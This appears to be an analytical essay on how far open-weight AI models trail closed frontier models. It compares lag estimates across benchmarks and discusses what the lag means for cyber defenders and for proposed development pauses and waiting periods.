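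A developer short of money could also keep training strong models but stop publishing the weights, so that customers have to pay for access. This would increase the open-weight lag without changing the lag between Chinese and American models. Alibaba has already sold Qwen3.7-Max this way. A similar decision by Moonshot would have a larger effect because Moonshot made the best open-weight model of late 2026.

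## Whether the lag has narrowed since 2023

People who follow AI often say that open-weight developers are catching up faster than they used to, but others, looking at much the same models, conclude that the lag has stayed the same or grown. The headline figures seem to support the first view. Epoch AI put open models about a year behind in late 2024, and in November 2026 Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days after a closed model had reached the same level on the Progress Index.

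The evidence supports a narrowing lag only if the early and late figures measure the same thing and the trend holds for other tests and starting dates. Even then, the lag in months may have fallen only because the leaders are improving faster, with followers as far behind in ability as before.

### The one-year lag of 2024

In November 2024, TIME reported on an Epoch AI study that compared the benchmark scores and training compute of hundreds of notable models released since 2018. Its lead researcher, Ben Cottier, said the best open model performed as well as closed models did about a year earlier. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, took about 16 months to match the first version of GPT-4. Epoch AI later gave the range of lags as 5 to 22 months.

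The 16-month lag for Llama and the 64-day lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro are measured differently. The 16 months run from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to Llama's in July 2024. Newer estimates, including the one for Kimi, count from the release of the first closed model to reach the open model's score. For Llama that model was GPT-4o, which makes its lag 71 days. By this method, the lag fell from 71 days to 64 in more than two years.

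Epoch AI's headline estimate of the lag fell from about a year in 2024 to three months in October 2025, but this drop doesn't by itself show that the lag narrowed. The three-month figure is an average over January 2023 to October 2025, so it includes most of the time when open models were supposedly a year behind.

There was still a real, sudden fall in the lag in 2024. In May, DeepSeek-V2, one ECI point below GPT-4, was almost 14 months behind. Eleven weeks later, Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind. About three ECI points separate the two open-weight models, but GPT-4's score lies between them, and the frontier had stayed close to that score for a year. The lag is measured from the start of that plateau for a model just below it, but only from the next frontier advance for a model just above it.

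### A lag that halves with each era

Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the lag has fallen steadily. They write for SemiAnalysis, a firm that analyses the AI and chip industries. They divide the history of language models into three eras and ask how long open-weight developers took to match the model that began each era. Each era has its own benchmarks, most of which they ran themselves. For each benchmark, they set the era's best result to 100 and scale the other results in proportion, then average across the benchmarks.

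| Era | Opening model | First open-weight model to match it | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | About 17 months |
| Reasoning | o1 | DeepSeek-R1-0528, May 2025 | 8.5 months |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 months |

The 17 months start in March 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo to developers. The three waits come from three different sets of tests, and each also depends on which model marks the start of its era. Changing the tests for each era is sensible, since the school-level maths problems of 2023 cannot distinguish between the models of 2026.

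Other reasonable choices give a different pattern. On GPQA Diamond, Epoch AI measured 30% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 38% for Llama 3-70B, an open-weight model from April 2024. Those scores would cut the first wait to under 14 months. Using the full o1 as the model to beat, instead of o1-preview, shortens the reasoning era's wait from 8.5 months to 5.7. For the agent era, Cloutier and colleagues start with Opus 4.5 because experts regard it as the first reliable agent model. GPT-5.2 came out 17 days later and scored higher on the same composite. Open-weight developers took six months to pass GPT-5.2, which they did with GLM-5.2.

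With those alternatives, the waits are 14, 5.7 and 6 months, so the drop after the first era remains but the later halving disappears. A different choice of tests could also lengthen the middle wait. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an earlier post about WeirdML, found that R1's May 2025 version had still not caught up with o1 on that benchmark's unusual machine-learning tasks.

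Cloutier and colleagues consider whether recent lags look short only because the leaders now spend longer on safety testing before release. They answer that leaders also delayed releases in the past. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before its release, while Claude Mythos, if its training ended in mid-February 2026, waited about 114 days before Anthropic released Claude Fable 5. If those two cases are typical, leaders now hold models back for less time than before, and the lag between laboratories has fallen by more than the public lag, but two models are too few to establish this.

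They are more open about what their composite misses. They write that Kimi K3 may score above Fable 5 on it, but that they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work. Fable 5 came out only 48 days before K3's weights, so the shortest lags may partly reflect what the tests leave out, such as the quality of the product around the model.

### About six months, year after year

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and helps build open models at the research institute Ai2, disagrees that followers are gaining. In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, Lambert (2026) wrote in February that every four to six months a new open-weight model sets off talk of a closing gap, while the actual gap holds at about six months. He thought a future lag of six to nine months was most likely. His view is more credible because an advocate of open models has little reason to play down their progress,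 but it is a judgement, and he offers no calculation for the six-month figure.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, distrusts the popular charts because public benchmarks are easier to train for and an average can hide one very weak result. He adds that a single figure for the gap doesn't show which capabilities are being compared. He makes an exception for coding, where he expects open-weight models to stay close because public code is plentiful and a computer can check whether a program works.

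By December, Lambert (2026) estimated in *Podcast #21* that Chinese open-weight models were four to six months behind and American ones eight to nine, except Amazon's Ergo, at six. The Chinese range, which covers the best open-weight models, is at or below the low end of his February forecast. The lag may therefore have narrowed somewhat during 2026, but both ranges are wide enough that it may not have changed. In a mid-2026 essay for Interconnects, he still expected the American closed laboratories to pull clearly ahead.

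### A peak and a low point 25 days apart

*How far behind are open models?*, the WeirdML team's comparison of held-out and public tests, reports that the lag was smallest in January 2025 and then grew until May 2026. The similarly named *How far behind is open-source AI?* reports that the lag peaked at about ten months in December 2024 and then fell to between 2 and 3.5 months.

DeepSeek released the models behind both turning points, V3 on 26 December 2024 and R1 on 20 January 2025. R1 was built on V3 but reasons at length before it answers. On the June 2026 Intelligence Index, which uses hard tests, V3 only matched Claude 3 Opus, a closed model almost ten months older. R1 brought open-weight models level with o1-preview on several tests four months after o1-preview's release. A trend line for the lag will probably slope down if it starts from V3 and up if it starts from R1.

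The main claims about the trend differ in most other respects too:

| Estimate | Data up to | Tests | What it follows | Trend in the lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloutier and colleagues | August 2026 | A new set for each era | Wait to match each era's opening model | Halves each era |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?* | June 2026 | Intelligence Index | Record-setting open-weight releases | Shorter since December 2024 |
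| Dborin | June 2026 | 18 measures | Best open-weight model each month | Flat, just under 5 months |
| Lambert | February 2026 | Judgement | Best open-weight models | Steady, about 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | May 2026 | 17 benchmarks | First open-weight model past each score | Longer since January 2025 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Progress Index | Major open-weight releases | Longer, then shorter |

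Much of the conflict goes away if one keeps to a single index and counts every lag to the day the weights came out. These are the lags in days for the open-weight models that earlier sections covered in most detail:

| Open-weight model | Weights released | Lag on the ECI | Lag on the Progress Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 71 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 34 | 130 |
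| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 173 | No figure |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 153 | No figure |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 144 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | No figure | 64 |

On the ECI, the lag was short in mid-2024 and at the start of 2025, much longer by January 2026, and somewhat shorter with each of Moonshot's next two releases. The WeirdML data show the growth in the lag but end before K3. Lambert's figure of six months fits February 2026, when he wrote, just after Kimi K2.5 came out, but it is much longer than the ECI lags of mid-2024 and early 2025. On the Progress Index, the lag has fallen since R1, but K3.1 Pro's lag of 64 days is only slightly shorter than Llama's 71.

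The only real contradiction left in the table is over R1, and it comes from a small difference in scores. R1 matches the full o1 on the ECI, but on the Progress Index it matches o1-preview, which came out three months earlier. Without R1, both indexes show the lag falling during 2026. AISI's hacking tests also suggest a fall, from 6–10 months for 2025 models to 4–7 months in July 2026. The evidence therefore supports a large drop in mid-2024, a rise during 2025 and a smaller fall in 2026, rather than a steady decline since 2023.

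### When the leaders speed up

The lag in months can shrink even if followers get no closer in ability, because it is roughly the score gap divided by how fast the leading models' scores rise. With an 8-point gap, the lag falls from 4 months to 2.7 if the leading models go from gaining 2 points a month to gaining 3.

In December 2024, the gap in scores was large but the lag in months was short. OpenAI's o1 beat Phi-4, the best downloadable model at the time, by 20 percentage points on GPQA Diamond, according to Epoch AI. But Phi-4 has 57.5% in Epoch AI's later table, and the closed o1-mini had reached 60% only three months before Phi-4 came out. Reasoning models had raised the top score so quickly that most of the 20-point gap opened in those three months.

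On the ECI, trailing models came closer to the frontier in score during the summer of 2026, but the lag in months hardly changed because the top score had almost stopped rising. From January to May, the average gap was 8 points and the lag, on a strict count, was about six months. On 1 September, Mozilla put the gap at five points. The best open-weight model in the data, Kimi K3, was then 5.9 months behind, counting from GPT-5.4 Pro's release on 5 March. GPT-5.5 Pro had scored 161.7 in April, and a five-point lead over K3 implies a top score of only about 162 in September.

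By December the position had reversed again. Raschka's figures imply that the frontier gained less than 14 points on the Progress Index between 9 June and the end of August, and more than 31 points in the next three months. On 3 December K3.1 Pro trailed by 31 points and 93 days. At the frontier's average pace since June, gaining 31 points would take four to six months, so the 93-day lag looks short partly because the frontier had just advanced so quickly.

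It is less clear how much the frontier sped up in 2026 as a whole. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead on the ECI changed hands 17 times after February 2024, and that the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks. Frequent changes of leader show strong competition, but not necessarily faster progress, because many small gains can add up to the same total as a few large ones. Epoch AI puts the long-run pace at 14 ECI points a year, or about 1.2 a month. The frontier gained about 1.7 points a month from GPT-5.2 Pro in December 2025 to GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026, before the summer pause. An 8-point gap equals 4.7 months at that faster pace and almost seven at the long-run pace. A change in speed of this size could produce most of the narrowing that people report in 2026.

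The halving that Cloutier and colleagues found may also owe a lot to the leaders' speed. They report that leading models came out every 213 days on average in the first era and every 120 days in the second. In the third, OpenAI and Anthropic released one every 51 days. Dividing each wait by the spacing for its era gives:

| Era | Wait in days | Days between leading releases | Releases per wait |
|---|---|---|---|
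| Early scaling | 510 | 213 | 2.4 |
| Reasoning | 258 | 120 | 2.2 |
| Agents | 147 | 51 | 2.9 |

Open-weight developers have stayed two to three releases behind the leading closed models since 2023. This does not prove that the gap in ability stayed constant, because some releases bring larger improvements than others, and The Decoder notes that the jumps between releases have become smaller.

A shorter lag still means that the follower covered the same ground faster than the leaders did. On the Progress Index, the closed frontier took 131 days, from 23 April to 1 September, to get from Kimi K3's level to K3.1 Pro's. Moonshot took 100 days, measured between the two weight releases, so its lag fell by 31 days, from 95 to 64. This comparison doesn't depend on how the index spaces its points, because both crossed the same two levels. But to close the score gap as well, Moonshot would have to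 gain points faster than the leaders are gaining them now, and the leaders' rate in the autumn was more than twice their summer rate.

### Why percentage gaps shrink

Some of the most quoted evidence that the lag has narrowed comes from percentage gaps between models on a benchmark or leaderboard. These gaps shrink over time even if the lag in months stays the same.

On a benchmark, the gap narrows because scores cannot exceed 100%. RedMonk (2026) shows this with GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems. Both open and closed models had more or less solved it within 16 months of GPT-3.5's result in December 2022. By late 2024, DeepSeek's model and Claude Sonnet both scored about 96%. RedMonk keeps such tests in its analysis as a record of how open models caught up, but warns that they no longer separate today's models.

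The ECI formula shows the size of the effect. For example, suppose a benchmark has ARC-AGI's slope of 0.21 and two models stay 8 ECI points apart. At first the leader is 4 points above the benchmark's difficulty and the follower is 4 points below it. Later both have gained 20 points.

| | Leader | Follower | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 70% | 30% | 40 points |
| After both gain 20 ECI points | 99% | 97% | 3 points |

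The difference in benchmark scores falls from 40 percentage points to about 3, while the capability gap stays at 8 points. At its long-run pace, the frontier gains 20 capability points in about 17 months. Someone who tracks a single benchmark for that long will therefore see what looks like near-total convergence, even if the trailing models are no closer in capability.

Percentages also mislead on leaderboards where people vote for the better of two answers. These leaderboards use Elo ratings, in which only the difference between two ratings has a meaning. In Epoch AI's data from August 2025, GPT-4 has a rating of 1,275 on one such leaderboard, LMArena, and Vicuna-13B, a small open-weight model from 2023, has 1,145, which is 10% lower. GPT-5 has 1,461 and a small Qwen model from July 2025 has 1,382, which is 5% lower, so the gap appears to halve. Adding 1,000 to every rating would fit the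 same votes equally well, but the gaps would then be 6% and 3%.

The ratings allow a sounder comparison because they predict how often people prefer one model to another. People would choose GPT-4 over Vicuna-13B about 68% of the time and GPT-5 over the Qwen model about 61% of the time. Between 2023 and 2025, then, models small enough to run on one graphics card did get closer to the leading models in voters' preferences, but by less than the earlier percentages suggest.

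### The forecast for 3 December 2026

In June 2026 Dborin drew a straight line through the shrinking lag on the Intelligence Index, and the line reached zero around 3 December. Raschka measured the lag on 3 December and found it was 93 days.

Raschka used the Progress Index, so this alone doesn't settle the matter, but the forecast also fails on the Intelligence Index. On that index, K3.1 Pro matches Claude Opus 5.5, which apparently came out between 4 September and 23 October. The lag on 3 December was therefore between 41 and 90 days, provided that the index's new version in November did not change which model K3.1 Pro matches.

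Dborin never believed the forecast and set it against the flat average across 18 measures. One reading from one index can't test that average.

On the Intelligence Index, the lag kept shrinking but stayed above zero. GLM-5.2 was 3.4 months behind in June, and K3.1 Pro was at most two months behind when its weights came out in November. So the failure doesn't show that the lag had stopped shrinking, either.

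There is good reason to doubt that the lag will fall in a straight line to zero. A developer can cut its lag from six months to three by doing more quickly what others have already shown to be possible, learning from their published methods and their models' outputs. To reach zero, it has to do something that nobody has released before, with less to copy. Unlike Dborin's line, the pattern that Cloutier and colleagues describe would never reach zero, because it halves the lag repeatedly, from 4.8 months to 2.4 and then 1.2.

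Mozilla's figures for task length contain a similar forecast, which has not yet come due. Closed models lead by 0.8 of a doubling, but open-weight models double their task length every 3.9 months and closed ones every 5.5. If both rates continued, open-weight models would draw level in

0.8 / (1/3.9 − 1/5.5) ≈ 11 months

Counting from Mozilla's September edition, that would be August 2027. The forecast is based on little data. A commenter on *How far behind are open models?* points out that METR gave Kimi K2 Thinking, the last open-weight model on its list, a time horizon of 58 minutes, about the same as Claude 3.7 Sonnet's. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, so Kimi K2 Thinking was more than eight months behind when it came out that November. That is about twice the 4.4-month lag Mozilla calculates from its trend lines.

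## What the lag says about the time that caution can buy

People who argue about AI policy often treat the lag as the time society has to prepare before open-weight models can do what the best closed models already do. The lag also comes up when a leading developer considers slowing down, because its rivals may catch up in the meantime.

### Preparation time for defenders

AISI applies the first argument to hacking in its July 2026 study. It describes the lag as time to prepare, when defenders who can use the best closed models have a chance to act before the same capabilities may become available without the same safeguards. AISI measured a lag of 4 to 7 months and concludes that this window is short. It repeats the advice of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre to organisations to get their basic security in order and use AI in their defences.

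This argument assumes that the lag was measured on the dangerous skill, that it will be about as long after the next jump in capability, that defenders can use the stronger model, and that they finish their work in time.

AISI tested hacking directly, so the lag it measured is a better guide to the danger than a general index would be. But a model that does well on the undefended networks in AISI's July tests may still fail against a well-guarded company. In that case, the time available to prepare is longer than the measured lag.

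AISI warns that the lag it measured does not predict whether open-weight models will repeat the large gains of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. One open-weight model, GLM-5.3, has done so in exploit development, though this is a single case. Its weights came out about 4.7 months after Anthropic's partners got Mythos Preview, which is within AISI's range. Fasano and colleagues wrote in September that models comparable to Mythos Preview "have now arrived".

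Defenders had uneven access to the leading closed models. Fasano and colleagues report that those who got Mythos Preview early, through Anthropic's Project Glasswing, used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, OpenAI and Anthropic both require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws. An organisation without access to any of these models gets the capability when the weights are released, the same day as attackers, so it has no head start however long the lag is.

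Even defenders with early access may run out of time, because after finding a flaw they must still fix it and get the update installed. Suppose the lag is five months. If a software supplier waits one month for access, takes two months to find and fix flaws, and needs another month to release the update, a hospital that uses the software has one month left to install it. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) expected in April that attacks on known but unpatched flaws would increase over the following months.

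The window also starts when the leader reaches a level, so part of it has passed by the time anyone publishes the lag. A reader of AISI's July study who wanted to prepare for another model like Mythos Preview had one to two months, rather than four to seven, before the weights of GLM-5.3 came out.

### Firefox fixes and a model behind the frontier

A model that trails the frontier can still do harm if it is good enough for a particular attack, and GLM-5.3 was good enough for at least one. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) tested it for Epoch AI on flaws in the Firefox browser that Mozilla had fixed in public code but not yet in the version people use. The model produced a working attack on all six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October, at about $1,000 each. It had up to 48 hours per attempt, and the fastest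 attack took 12. Barry put the same model six to seven months behind the closed frontier on Epoch AI's hacking index.

The $1,000 is the cost of one more attack after the preparation. The whole Firefox project cost over $100,000, including experiments and a realistic offline test environment. Similar attempts on Google Chrome failed after about $100,000 of computing, but Ament and colleagues do not take this as strong evidence that better instructions or a stronger open-weight model would also fail.

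The result matters for the preparation argument because publishing a fix can help attackers. Firefox and Chrome now update every week. If a developer publishes a fix just after one update and ships it in the next, users wait seven days. An attacker who needs two days to build an attack then has five days to use it, and longer against people who are slow to update. Ament and colleagues advise developers to keep fixes private until they are ready to ship and to ship them sooner, both of which developers can do without access to a frontier model.

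None of this shows that attackers gain more than defenders overall. Ament and colleagues make no claim about which side gains more, and Fasano and colleagues note that defenders can also use GLM-5.3.

Lawfare argued in July 2026 that governments should prepare for a world in which everybody has a model as capable as Claude Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. It recommended less effort on guardrails and export bans for frontier models, and more on tightening security. If the lag of 12 to 15 months for small models also holds for hacking, a desktop equivalent of Mythos 5, which came out in June 2026, would arrive between June and September 2027.

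### When one leader slows down

Suppose a leading company would reach the next level of capability in month 3, but stops work for P months. It now gets there in month 3 + P. A follower that is L months behind and keeps its pace gets there in month 3 + L. The level first appears on whichever date is earlier, so:

delay to the next level = the smaller of P and L

The table gives this delay for a rival closed laboratory one month behind and for an open-weight developer four months behind, Epoch AI's average for early 2026.

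| Leader stops for | Nearest follower 1 month behind | Nearest follower 4 months behind |
|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 2 weeks | 2 weeks |
| 6 weeks | 1 month | 6 weeks |
| 3 months | 1 month | 3 months |
| 6 months | 1 month | 4 months |
| 12 months | 1 month | 4 months |

If only one company stops, the one-month column usually applies, since OpenAI and Anthropic were between a week and about four months apart in 2026. The four-month column applies only if every closed developer ahead of the open-weight models also stops.

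These figures are upper limits in one respect, because P assumes that work towards the next level stops. A company that halts a training run but continues its research loses less than P. L is also uncertain, because it is the lag between the laboratories at a level neither has reached.

The table shows when the first developer reaches the next level, which is the date that matters for some risks, such as a company losing control of its own model. For misuse of downloadable models, the important date is when the weights come out, and under these assumptions a pause doesn't change it. Suppose all the closed developers stop for three months and the open-weight follower is four months behind. The first closed model at the new level arrives in month 6 instead of month 3, but the open-weight model still arrives in month 7. Defenders then have one month with the stronger closed model before the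 open-weight model arrives, instead of four.

So a pause can shorten the preparation time that AISI describes. It still gives defenders three more months before any company has the new capability, but they have to work with weaker models during those months. A pause delays misuse of open-weight models only if it slows the followers too.

### Followers who learn from the leader

Slower AI progress in the United States might also slow China. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) argues that it would, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to distil and worse algorithms and models to steal.

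The size of this effect depends on how well followers can advance alone. Suppose the leader pauses when it is three months from the next level and the same follower is four months behind. In month 4 the follower matches the leader's last model and has nothing better to copy. If it then advances at half its usual pace, the remaining three months of progress take six, and it reaches the next level in month 10 instead of month 7. A long enough pause would then delay that level from month 3 to month 10, a delay of seven months instead of four.

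Followers may be able to progress without copying the leaders, however. Axios reports that Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 to find vulnerabilities by letting it practise hacking tasks in controlled environments. A developer can do that without any outputs from a leading model, as long as it can build the tasks and check the results. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* suggests that the simplest explanation for Z.ai's progress is that the company is very good at its job. The first GLM model dates from March 2021, so its developers have been building these models for longer than almost anyone else in the industry. Z.ai may still have used distillation, but its training method and experience make it less likely to stall without a leader to copy.

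Lifland and colleagues are also writing about rules for all American companies. If Anthropic stopped alone, Chinese developers could still learn from new OpenAI and Google models. Their argument therefore supports a national slowdown much more strongly than it supports a pause by one company.

### Arguments about pausing alone

*Three Points About AI Safety* (Decker, 2026) argues that a company needs a lead to take precautions that slow it down, such as closer monitoring during training or a delay when something looks risky. Decker says that if the leading companies paused now, trailing ones would catch up and take more risks. (The AI company Mechanize sponsored the post, though Decker says his views are independent.) His argument is persuasive against long pauses, since a leader that stops for six months with a rival one month behind ends up five months behind. It is less persuasive against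 a two-week pause, which would leave the leader ahead.

*Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) defends a proposal that falls between the two, in which a company stops its frontier training, moves staff to alignment work and products, and resumes if others do not join. If nobody joins, the company has lost at most the length of the trial. If the nearest rival joins, the limit on the delay becomes the lag of the closest developer still working. Irving acknowledges that the company would have to judge from ambiguous evidence whether others were responding, and companies rarely act on such evidence.

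Others want the leader to go faster and use its lead later. *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026) describes such a plan by the writer Scott Alexander, in which safety-minded companies would build very powerful AI as far ahead of everyone else as possible, work on making it safe, and release it just before less careful rivals could release theirs.

If a leader with a four-month lead speeds up by two months and its followers keep their pace, it has six months instead of four to work on the powerful model before they catch up. But it gains those two months only by building a dangerous model sooner. Speeding up makes sense only if safety research on that model is worth much more than the same research on weaker ones, and if the followers can't speed up by copying. *Contra Scott on SURA* objects that this plan amounts in practice to the openly nationalist case for racing, since both assume that the right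 people should build dangerous AI first.

### The delays that Amodei announced and proposed

Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, but wants AI development to slow enough for companies to manage its risks. In November 2026 he proposed that American law impose a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, during which a company could not use a much stronger new model to improve the capabilities of the next one. An agency could lengthen the wait. Anthropic voluntarily adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

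*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei calls six weeks very substantial, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that models how AI could speed up AI research, expects a much smaller effect on dangerous capabilities. Its median estimate in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) is a delay of only 2 to 3 days, which Lifland says is probably a little too low.

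Lifland explains that Anthropic delayed pretraining without stopping its research and development. In January the company can presumably start the run with everything its researchers have learned since November, so the model should be better than one begun then. It may come out six weeks later than planned, but later models, which matter more for the forecast, are delayed very little. The two descriptions are therefore compatible, because a six-week delay uses up much of a lead over a rival but only slightly slows research.

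Days of delay are also a poor measure of what Anthropic was trying to achieve. Amodei said the aims were to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights. Better security also protects the lead, since a rival that steals the weights has no lag. One commenter on StanislavKrym's post adds that Anthropic is moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety. Unlike the six-week delay alone, that would slow the research itself.

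Lifland expects more from the waiting period because it applies every time a stronger model could start helping to build the next one. The estimates use two milestones: AI that fully automates AI research, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

| Measure | Delay to automated AI research | Delay to automated white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
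| 60- to 90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |

These are medians of wide distributions. Lifland generously assumes that the longer wait begins in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. Amodei's version covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so a company that improved its models in many small steps might rarely have to wait.

Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the same group's forecasting model for a later milestone, superintelligence. In it, a 60-day wait for each new AI model delayed superintelligence by 126 days, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The waits add up over successive AI models, but not in full, because researchers keep using the best one already in use, which is only slightly weaker. If research stopped completely for 60 days after each of six new AI models,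 the total delay would be 360 days. Their result agrees with Lifland's but doesn't independently confirm it, because both come from the same forecasting model.

Rivals would do little to reduce the effect of Anthropic's own measures, because the 2 to 3 days from the training delay and the two weeks from the shorter wait are both less than a one-month lead. The measures' effect is limited mainly because Anthropic's research continues. But if one company adopted a 60-day wait, a rival one month behind could reach automated AI research first and cut the two-month delay in half.

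If the longer wait were law, it would bind all the leading American companies, and the closest competitors it didn't cover would be Chinese. They were about six months behind in mid-2026, so a delay of 3.5 to 5 months would just fit within the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with Amodei that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down.

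The lead is too short for the longer delays that some people want. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) proposes that companies spend no more than 15% of their computing power on capabilities research. It estimates that a cap from January 2027 would delay the rapid, self-reinforcing phase of AI progress by a year. If only American companies followed the cap and Chinese developers kept their pace, that delay would shrink by about half.

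Gould and Bostock quote Amodei's earlier hope that pacing might provide "an extra year or two", and doubt that his present proposals would do so. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He would pause research as soon as possible and use the time to seek an agreement with China. If that failed, he would have American companies resume as slowly as they could without losing their lead.
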